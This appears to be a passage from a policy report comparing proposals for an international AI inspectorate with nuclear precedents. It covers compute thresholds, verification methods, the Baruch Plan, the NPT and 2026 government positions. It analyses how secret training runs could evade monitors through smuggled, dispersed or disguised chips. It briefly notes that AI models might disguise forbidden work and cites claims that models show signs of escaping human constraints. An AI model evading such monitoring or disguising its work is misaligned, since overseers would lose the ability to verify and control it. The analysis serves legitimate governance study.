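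Other states would have duties but no vote. They could recommend changes, speak at Council meetings if invited and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could amend the agreement by itself, and the amendment would bind everyone. The ozone treaty can also bind a country to a new deadline that the country opposes, but that country has a vote.

Scher and colleagues write that their Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA, not the NPT, and its 35 members take most decisions by majority. The proposed Council has two members and needs unanimity, so it is much closer to the joint commissions through which American and Soviet officials ran their arms control treaties.

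The technical staff would still have one unusual power. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare or the limits on research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW cannot change the rules that states must follow. Being able to act this quickly would suit a fast-moving technology, although the United States or China could still veto the change.

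#### How it would inspect and enforce

MIRI's draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and would normally face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But it would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, whereas inspectors under the chemical convention may wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

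The United States and China would rely mainly on their own officials and spies. Inspectors from both countries would have to examine the code for each medium-sized training run, then approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. This arrangement is closer to the missile treaties, under which Americans and Soviets inspected each other, than to the IAEA, which has an international staff.

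If a state broke the rules, the Council could order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A single state could take such action without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The action would have to be proportionate and, except in emergencies, follow milder measures. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

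The legal basis for this is weak. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject its use against a danger that may lie years ahead. The parties can promise one another not to retaliate, but they cannot take rights away from a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, which damaged the enrichment plants but ended inspectors' access to them.

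A country could leave the agreement on twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. North Korea's departure from the NPT shows why the proposal includes such a rule.

Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as guesses and accept that governments are not ready to sign it. They set out smaller steps that could come first, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. They also warn that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work for AI.

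### Proposals from companies and governments

The heads of leading AI companies also made proposals in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI called in February, June and July for an IAEA-like body and for a forum led by the United States. Both would be international, but other countries would probably have less say in a forum with a permanent leader than in an agency where they could vote. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a national regulator modelled on aviation regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body paid for by industry, and a joint standards body was announced in September. Such standards can apply across borders without a treaty, but they bind a company only if it volunteers or a government makes them compulsory.

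Amodei's proposal borrows from aviation, as does the one by Trager and colleagues. Amodei's model is the national aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft and licenses airlines. Trager and colleagues draw on ICAO, which checks whether national regulators are doing their job. The two proposals are therefore compatible, and a country with a regulator like Amodei's would find it easier to get the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose.

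On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay that proposed limits on the capabilities of AI systems but did not say who would enforce them. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they proposed limiting compute instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A limit on capabilities therefore depends on someone testing models during development, with the authority to stop the work.

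Some governments and official advisers want broader institutions. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by mostly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign experts, supports a system centred on the United Nations. It also criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls, which Belfield's chip agreement would build on. According to Belfield, France's national AI commission called for a world organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

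### One training run under three designs

Suppose a company secretly starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times an agreed limit of 10²⁴. On 5,000 H100 chips, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take a little under twelve days.

Under the certification scheme, the company's own government would have to detect the unlicensed run. If the company rented its chips, their owner should have refused to serve an unlicensed customer. If it owned them, the national regulator would need another way to find out. The regulator would then stop the run and punish the company under national law. The international organisation would have no part in this and might learn of the case only at its next review of the country. If it found that the regulator had been careless or had deliberately ignored the violation, it could withdraw the country's certificate, and other states could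 then restrict imports. By then the model would have existed for months. The scheme gives governments a reason to supervise companies well, but it gives the international organisation no means of stopping a particular run.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would treat the same run differently, because crossing the threshold is allowed. The company's offence would be avoiding the tests. A report from the firm renting out the chips, records of chip sales or an unexplained rise in electricity use might reveal the run. The national institute would test the partly trained model, and the government would have to halt the work if the institute found an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, training could continue. The treaty's listed provisions contain no penalty for a government that ignores its institute, although the authors suggest that trade and a share in AI's benefits could encourage states to comply.

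Under MIRI's agreement, the run would be illegal whatever the tests showed. The company would be using more than 300 times the computing power that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. If the chips were in a declared data centre, the monitors there should notice quickly. If the chips were hidden, the run would have to be discovered by foreign intelligence or revealed by a whistleblower, to whom other states would offer asylum. The company's government would have to stop the run as soon as it learned of it. If it did not, another state could complain, and the government would have five days to explain itself. Because five days is more than 40% of the time the company needs to finish the run, the accusing state might ask for a challenge inspection at once.

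The outcome would then depend on where the company was. If it was in Brazil, the United States and China could agree within hours to send inspectors, and could then demand the chips or call for sanctions. If it was in the United States, the American government could veto both the inspection and any finding of a violation. China could still impose its own sanctions, sabotage the data centre or attack it. It could also appeal to the UN Security Council, as the draft suggests, but the United States has a veto there too.

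## Whether AI offers inspectors something to measure

The argument for giving AI an inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW has five premises:

1. The danger crosses borders, so no country can protect itself alone.
2. The danger depends on something that inspectors can measure.
3. Inspectors can settle whether a state is complying without giving away its secrets.
4. The leading states would submit to inspection.
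5. The inspectorate could keep pace with the technology.

An inspectorate needs all five premises to hold, while an advisory panel can manage with much less. The premises about measurement and secrecy are largely technical, and by 2026 engineers had studied both closely enough to identify their strengths and weaknesses.

### Chips in the role of plutonium

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate would have it measure compute. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) says chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs use too much power and equipment to hide easily, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and regulators can count the operations the chips perform.

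Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a method they call compute accounting. Inspectors would try to match all large-scale computing in a country to permitted uses. If they succeeded, none would be left for a forbidden use. Baker and colleagues prefer this to tracking electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up too little space.

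Very few companies can make AI chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). According to Belfield, each type of specialised equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Brundage concludes that chip supply chains would be much easier to monitor than nuclear ones.

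The biggest sites would also be very hard for a government to hide from its rivals' satellites. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the computing power of the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Gigawatt-scale sites, which use roughly as much power as a million American homes, take about two years to build.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects, so an honest data centre operator should be able to account for every one, just as a nuclear plant operator can for every sealed fuel assembly. But inspectors could learn little about a chip's use from its location. A chip could be training a forbidden model in its declared rack, whereas plutonium would have to leave its sealed store to be used in a bomb. Inspectors would therefore need to know both where the chips are and what they are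 calculating.

### Registries, visits and checks on workloads

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no new science. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a registry to work well for new chips, because a treaty's members could in the worst case halt production at the few factories that make them.

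Chips already on the market are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more work would reduce the untraced chips to around a million. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to reconstruct past production, as the IAEA did in South Africa and North Korea.

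The registry would also need a way to check that chips are where their owners say. In one method, trusted servers send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by having a device closer to the server answer for it. Ansari reports an estimate that the software and several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

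*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a cruder test, in which the authorities ask a buyer to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice. A buyer who has secretly resold it cannot comply. The paper recommends developing such methods to enforce American export controls, a use that would also test the methods for a later treaty.

Site visits need no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras, and measure how much power and data flow in and out. They would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Most treaty proposals would restrict training but not inference.

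Software can often tell the two apart, and distinguish both from ordinary computing, by how a cluster uses power, memory and its network. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate they would misjudge 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who try to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or the AI models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

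Stronger checks would examine the calculation itself. In a "proof of training", the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors choose a few of these intervals and repeat the training to see whether they get the same result. Another idea is to build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If chip makers began at the end of 2026, the meters would become widespread some time between 2032 and 2034.

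| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness in 2026, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now | Labour-intensive, and not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is computing on a large scale | Usable now as a rough guide | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Operators may disguise the work |
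| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near term | Misses smuggled and untraced chips |
| Location checks by timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | Reveal nothing about what it is doing |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run was as described | Needs research | Cannot reveal an undeclared run |
| Meters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | Older chips lack them |

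Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, where they think inspectors with permanent access could combine several imperfect checks and have the power cut off if doubts remained. That would certainly prevent illegal training, but it would also shut down anything that hospitals, banks and other customers were running on the same chips. Better workload checks are therefore valuable mainly because they would reduce this disruption enough for governments to keep the treaty.

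### How quickly a limit on compute wears out

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40% of this speed:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

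10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Such a cluster would draw about 100 megawatts, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. But as training methods and data improve, developers need fewer operations to train an equally capable model, so the limit gradually becomes less effective.

Nobody knows exactly how quickly the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability is falling. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of a halving every 8.4 months for the main stage of training, or a 2.7-fold fall each year, but notes that estimates from different sources vary by a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's personal best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance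 that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The table applies three of these rates to the example. It shows how many chips of the same speed a company would need to train an equally capable model in the same 29 days.

| Time since the original run | Halving every 8.4 months | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 37,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
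| 2 years | 14,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 3 years | 5,100 | 100 | 1 |

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how visible data centres of different sizes would be. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has large cooling towers beside a fairly small building, which looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

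At Ho's best guess, a secret project could shrink in one year from an obvious target to the edge of what satellites can reliably find, and in three years to the size of a container. At the slower rate in the table, shrinking to 10,000 chips would take about 28 months. A project willing to train for longer would not need better algorithms, because 10,000 chips could complete the original run in about 290 days.

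The table may exaggerate how much small projects gain. Ho describes evidence that some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is of this kind, a hidden cluster will benefit less than a huge data centre. But Ho attributes much of the rest of the progress to better training data, some of which comes from larger models. An early experiment in training a small model to imitate a bigger one preserved 97% of the bigger model's abilities with 3% of the original computation. A model trained well under a treaty's limit could therefore acquire abilities from one trained far above it.

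Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Inspectors could probably keep monitoring the leading companies for a long time, because their sites are getting bigger. But preventing everyone from reaching a fixed level of danger gets harder every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, monitor smaller clusters and restrict research into more efficient training. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft agreement contains a research ban for this reason.

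### Smuggled, scattered and repurposed chips

Not every chip would enter a registry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. They could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in nineteen months, or a run one-tenth that size in two months.

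If the million or so untraced chips were all at one site, they could do the same run in three days, but the site would need about a gigawatt of power and would be almost impossible to hide. The greater danger is that a state might spread the chips among many smaller sites or disguise one large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

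Developers can also train one model across several distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents. These models are small by current standards, but the technique is improving. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but admits that a competent state might evade the traffic monitoring.

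Chips that a company bought to run a chatbot can usually train a new model too. Compute accounting therefore covers every large cluster, whatever its declared purpose, which means inspecting many more businesses than the ones that train frontier models. Ordinary graphics cards and older chips are a further gap, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse them.

Inspectors would have evidence besides hardware. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the most capable AI, so other governments might notice if a country recruited many of them and they stopped publishing. This evidence becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

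### Copied and published models

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors but could not prove that no other copy existed.

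Bacteria also pose this problem, though plutonium does not, and it was one of the American arguments against an inspectorate for biological weapons. Defenders of compute controls reply that inspectors should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. That is a good answer until such a model exists, but it offers little help afterwards. Barnett thinks that containing one by monitoring all the hardware able to run it might be prohibitively difficult.

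Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights. In late 2026 the best of these open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run many of them on their own computers. Users can also remove a model's safety training cheaply. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers did so with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Modifications this small would fall below every proposed compute threshold.

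Training the strongest open models still takes large clusters, so inspectors could reach the developers before they publish. If a treaty allowed publication, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model would spread to anyone with suitable hardware within a few months at most. A treaty would therefore have to restrict publication as well as training. Gomes opposes such restrictions, arguing that they would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign suppliers and push users towards unsupervised services. Gomes would instead build checks into chips, overseen by a body with functions similar to the IAEA's, but these checks would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

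### No agreed dangerous amount

The IAEA can plan its inspections around the significant quantity because physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb, but compute has no such minimum. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the four detailed agreements they compared would ban training runs above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. A 2025 plan whose lead author is the campaigner Andrea Miotti begins licensing at 10²⁵ and bans runs only above 10²⁷, a million times the cap in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty.

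These limits differ partly because they are meant to guard against different dangers. They are also uncertain because the number of operations used in training does not determine what a model can do. Developers can improve a finished model with a little more training, or let it work longer on each problem, which shifts computing from training to use. A model trained within the limit may then perform like one trained beyond it.

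A limit can be useful even if it is uncertain. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is approximate, and governments could likewise choose a cautious compute limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But the right compute limit might fall by half or more within a year, while 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

### The doubts of the IAEA's own head

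Rafael Grossi heads the IAEA, the agency on which these proposals are modelled. In July 2026 he said he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He called the "algorithmic universe" so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, in which an organisation would work with leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom.

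In October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy argued in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that a comprehensive ban on AI would be technically almost impossible to verify, because developers keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has a vast number of users, and companies can build it into many other systems.

Both objections are strong against supervising AI in general, but weaker against limiting the largest training runs, because inspectors can count chips without understanding the algorithms that run on them. The IAEA did not need to understand everything about Iran's nuclear research to measure its uranium. But the algorithms determine how many chips a dangerous model needs, so whoever sets or revises the limit would still face the complexity Grossi describes. His alternative of common criteria and guarantees from companies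 is also fairly close to what many advocates of inspection want, since somebody would still have to check that companies complied.

### Applying the IAEA's evaluation of whole countries

The IAEA does not rely on measurement alone. For each of 24 tools that the Agency uses to evaluate whole countries, Krawec looked for a counterpart in AI model development and in compute. She considered how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it would need countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

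Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. She rates a public database of information about AI as highly feasible. Independent researchers could build it from company announcements, scientific papers, patents, leaks and shipping records, without permission from any government or developer. She gives voluntary reporting by companies a medium rating, because they already publish some information about their models but choose what to include. She gives a low rating to itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. These would need a central body with the power to demand them.

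The ratings suggest that the parts of the nuclear system that depend least on inspectors are the easiest to copy. These parts also provide the weakest evidence. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres resembles the database Krawec has in mind, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten it had located sites holding about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It concentrated on large facilities, so a broader search would find more, but public information is scarce for the smaller facilities where a cheat would want to hide.

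Krawec mainly recommends combining public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks, so that each can expose errors in the others. A country might declare few chips while its electricity use, imports and hiring all pointed to many more. None of these would prove a violation, but together they would help inspectors decide where to ask questions. This method is probably the most useful thing an AI body could take from the IAEA, and a group of researchers or governments could start using it before any treaty exists.

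### Inspecting without giving away secrets

An AI company's secrets include its model weights, training methods and data. Leaking some of these would weaken the treaty as well as harm the company. If an inspector leaked a more efficient training method, every rival would need fewer chips to build the same model, and the compute limit would become less effective.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, an outside AI evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure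 of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

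An evaluator can study a company's secrets and publish a conclusion without revealing them, at least when the company agrees. The IAEA similarly publishes conclusions about countries while keeping the underlying data confidential. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader has to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. American readers may be willing to do that, but a Chinese official deciding whether an American company had broken a treaty would be much less likely to trust an American organisation that the company had invited in.

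An inspectorate could reduce this difficulty by asking a narrower question. METR had to judge how quickly research was progressing and why, which required broad access and much interpretation. Whether a cluster has exceeded a compute limit is closer to a yes-or-no question, and in principle an instrument could check this without showing anyone the model. Some chips, including the H100, already have protected areas that can certify what software is running. But Ansari notes that existing protected areas do not work across many chips at once, which a large training run would require, and that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on other processors.

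Both sides would also have to trust the instrument. A government might suspect a rival of tampering with a chip designed or made on the rival's territory. One proposal is for both sides to inspect a neutral computer cluster and use it to repeat parts of a training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link through which a whole data centre communicates with the outside world. The paper describes AI verification as a recent field, and none of these techniques has yet had to withstand a government determined to defeat it.

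The compromise at uranium enrichment plants, where inspectors mostly stay out of the centrifuge halls, offers a more immediate model. AI inspectors could similarly count chips, measure power use and monitor outgoing data without seeing a company's code or weights, and could do most of this with methods available in 2026. These checks would make it hard to remove chips from a declared site unnoticed, but would only partly assure inspectors that the remaining chips were serving customers rather than training a forbidden model.

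## Whether leading states and companies would accept oversight

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre only if the host government lets them in. Three of the five premises therefore depend more on politics than on engineering: that governments see the danger as shared, that the leading states would accept inspection, and that an inspectorate could keep pace with AI. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to hand its nuclear industry to an international authority, but the offer failed over problems that an AI treaty would also have to solve.

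### The Baruch Plan

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. The American government asked a small group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether inspection could work. They concluded that it could not if each nation ran its own plants, because inspectors would constantly have to judge what the owners intended. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any other uranium mining would then be a violation, whatever the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

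Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He had added a provision that states that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, which historians put at about nine, only once the control system was working.

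Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. They would work out controls later, and the veto would stay.

Both governments had good reasons for their preferred order. Baruch's system would have begun with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check.

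The veto probably mattered less than the argument over it suggested. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch's clause on punishment added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviets refuse. If a great power seized the authority's plants, other countries would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were. But the Soviet Union expected American allies to outvote it in any international body, so it saw the veto as its only protection.

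At the end of December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks dwindled over the next two years. Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

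An AI treaty would face the same dispute over which step comes first. If it began with a registry of chips, China would have to reveal any hidden clusters while American companies, which have far more computing power, went on training. If it began with a halt to training, the Americans would give up their lead before anyone could confirm that China had stopped too. But a pause in training is much easier to reverse than the destruction of an arsenal, so both governments could halt training for a few weeks at a time while inspectors tried out their methods. This would limit what either side lost if the other cheated.

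### The bargain that worked later

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, which became the IAEA. It would promote peaceful nuclear technology and leave weapons alone. The spread of weapons still worried both superpowers. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. By 1968 the two superpowers had agreed on the NPT.

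The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to help others acquire any, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other parties agreed not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to share equipment and knowledge committed to doing so.

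Many governments resented the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India never joined it. West German and Japanese companies complained that inspectors would interrupt their work and might learn their secrets, while American competitors escaped both burdens. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. The offers addressed much of the companies' complaint, though they put no limit on either country's weapons. The Agency has inspected only a few of the plants offered, since it gains little by monitoring civilian uranium in a country that may lawfully build bombs.

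Peaceful technology only partly explains why states accepted the bargain. West Germany and Japan also had American military protection. In the 1970s the United States heavily pressured South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to drop work that could have led to a bomb. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm had less effect. They and the four other states that have since built nuclear weapons still had about 12,000 warheads in the mid-2020s, down from a peak of roughly 70,000.

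Copying this bargain for AI would exempt the countries that most need inspection. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. An agency that inspected only other countries could stop new competitors, which both might like, but it would not prevent an accident or a reckless decision at the companies most likely to build a dangerous system first.

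### When leading powers have opened their sites

The leading powers have sometimes accepted inspection themselves. After decades of refusing foreign inspectors, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States in 1987 that abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. American inspectors were then stationed for up to 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not see how the factories built their other products. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could work in much the same way.

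The American government proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but once the Soviet Union started to agree, the American armed forces and intelligence services worried about what Soviet visitors would see. The government withdrew the idea and settled for a list of sites. The United States was similarly cautious about the Chemical Weapons Convention. It ratified the convention in 1997, but a law that Congress passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

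Argentina and Brazil offer a smaller but more encouraging example. Both had run secret enrichment programmes under military governments, and neither belonged to the NPT. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They brought in the IAEA by a separate agreement later that year. By then, however, both countries had elected governments that had decided against building the bomb, and inspections helped each government believe that the other did not want it.

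In all these cases, states opened their sites after deciding they would rather limit the weapon than race to build more. Inspection made that decision safer, but there is little sign that it led states to make it. The arrangements have also depended on continued goodwill. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and the last treaty that provided for American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

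### What an AI body could offer in return

The United States and China would gain little from technical assistance, because they already have the technology. But an inspectorate could give them reliable information about each other. That information is most useful to a government that would slow down if it knew its rival was doing the same, and of very little use to one that intends to win the race regardless.

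Other countries want access to AI and a say in the rules. At a November 2026 summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build countries' skills. But this help is a weaker inducement to accept oversight than reactors were in the 1960s, since people almost anywhere can already download capable open models. The pools would also give inspectors more clusters to watch, though small ones would pose little danger.

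Help with testing looks more promising. AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN panel brief described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A shared testing service would let a small country find such faults without giving anyone the means to train a more dangerous model. Such a service would resemble the IAEA's help with medical uses of radiation.

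Countries that buy AI can also set conditions. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, before selling in a market. Barbados is too small a customer to make a company change its plans, but a bloc that included the European Union might be large enough. Such conditions apply only to the models that companies sell, so they would not cover systems kept for a company's own research.

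### Where governments stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026, officials in several countries were describing advanced AI as a danger to everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, told the prime minister in a letter that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI model will always do what its developers want (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). In China, a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

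#### The UN's call for a framework

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres called for a framework on AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. The summit's joint call asked governments only to "begin discussions". Nobody has yet said whether the framework would be binding or who would provide the oversight.

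The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the countries with the most capable AI have the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two of those countries have a veto on the Council.

#### Britain's proposed compact

A week after the summit, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI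 Security Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami.

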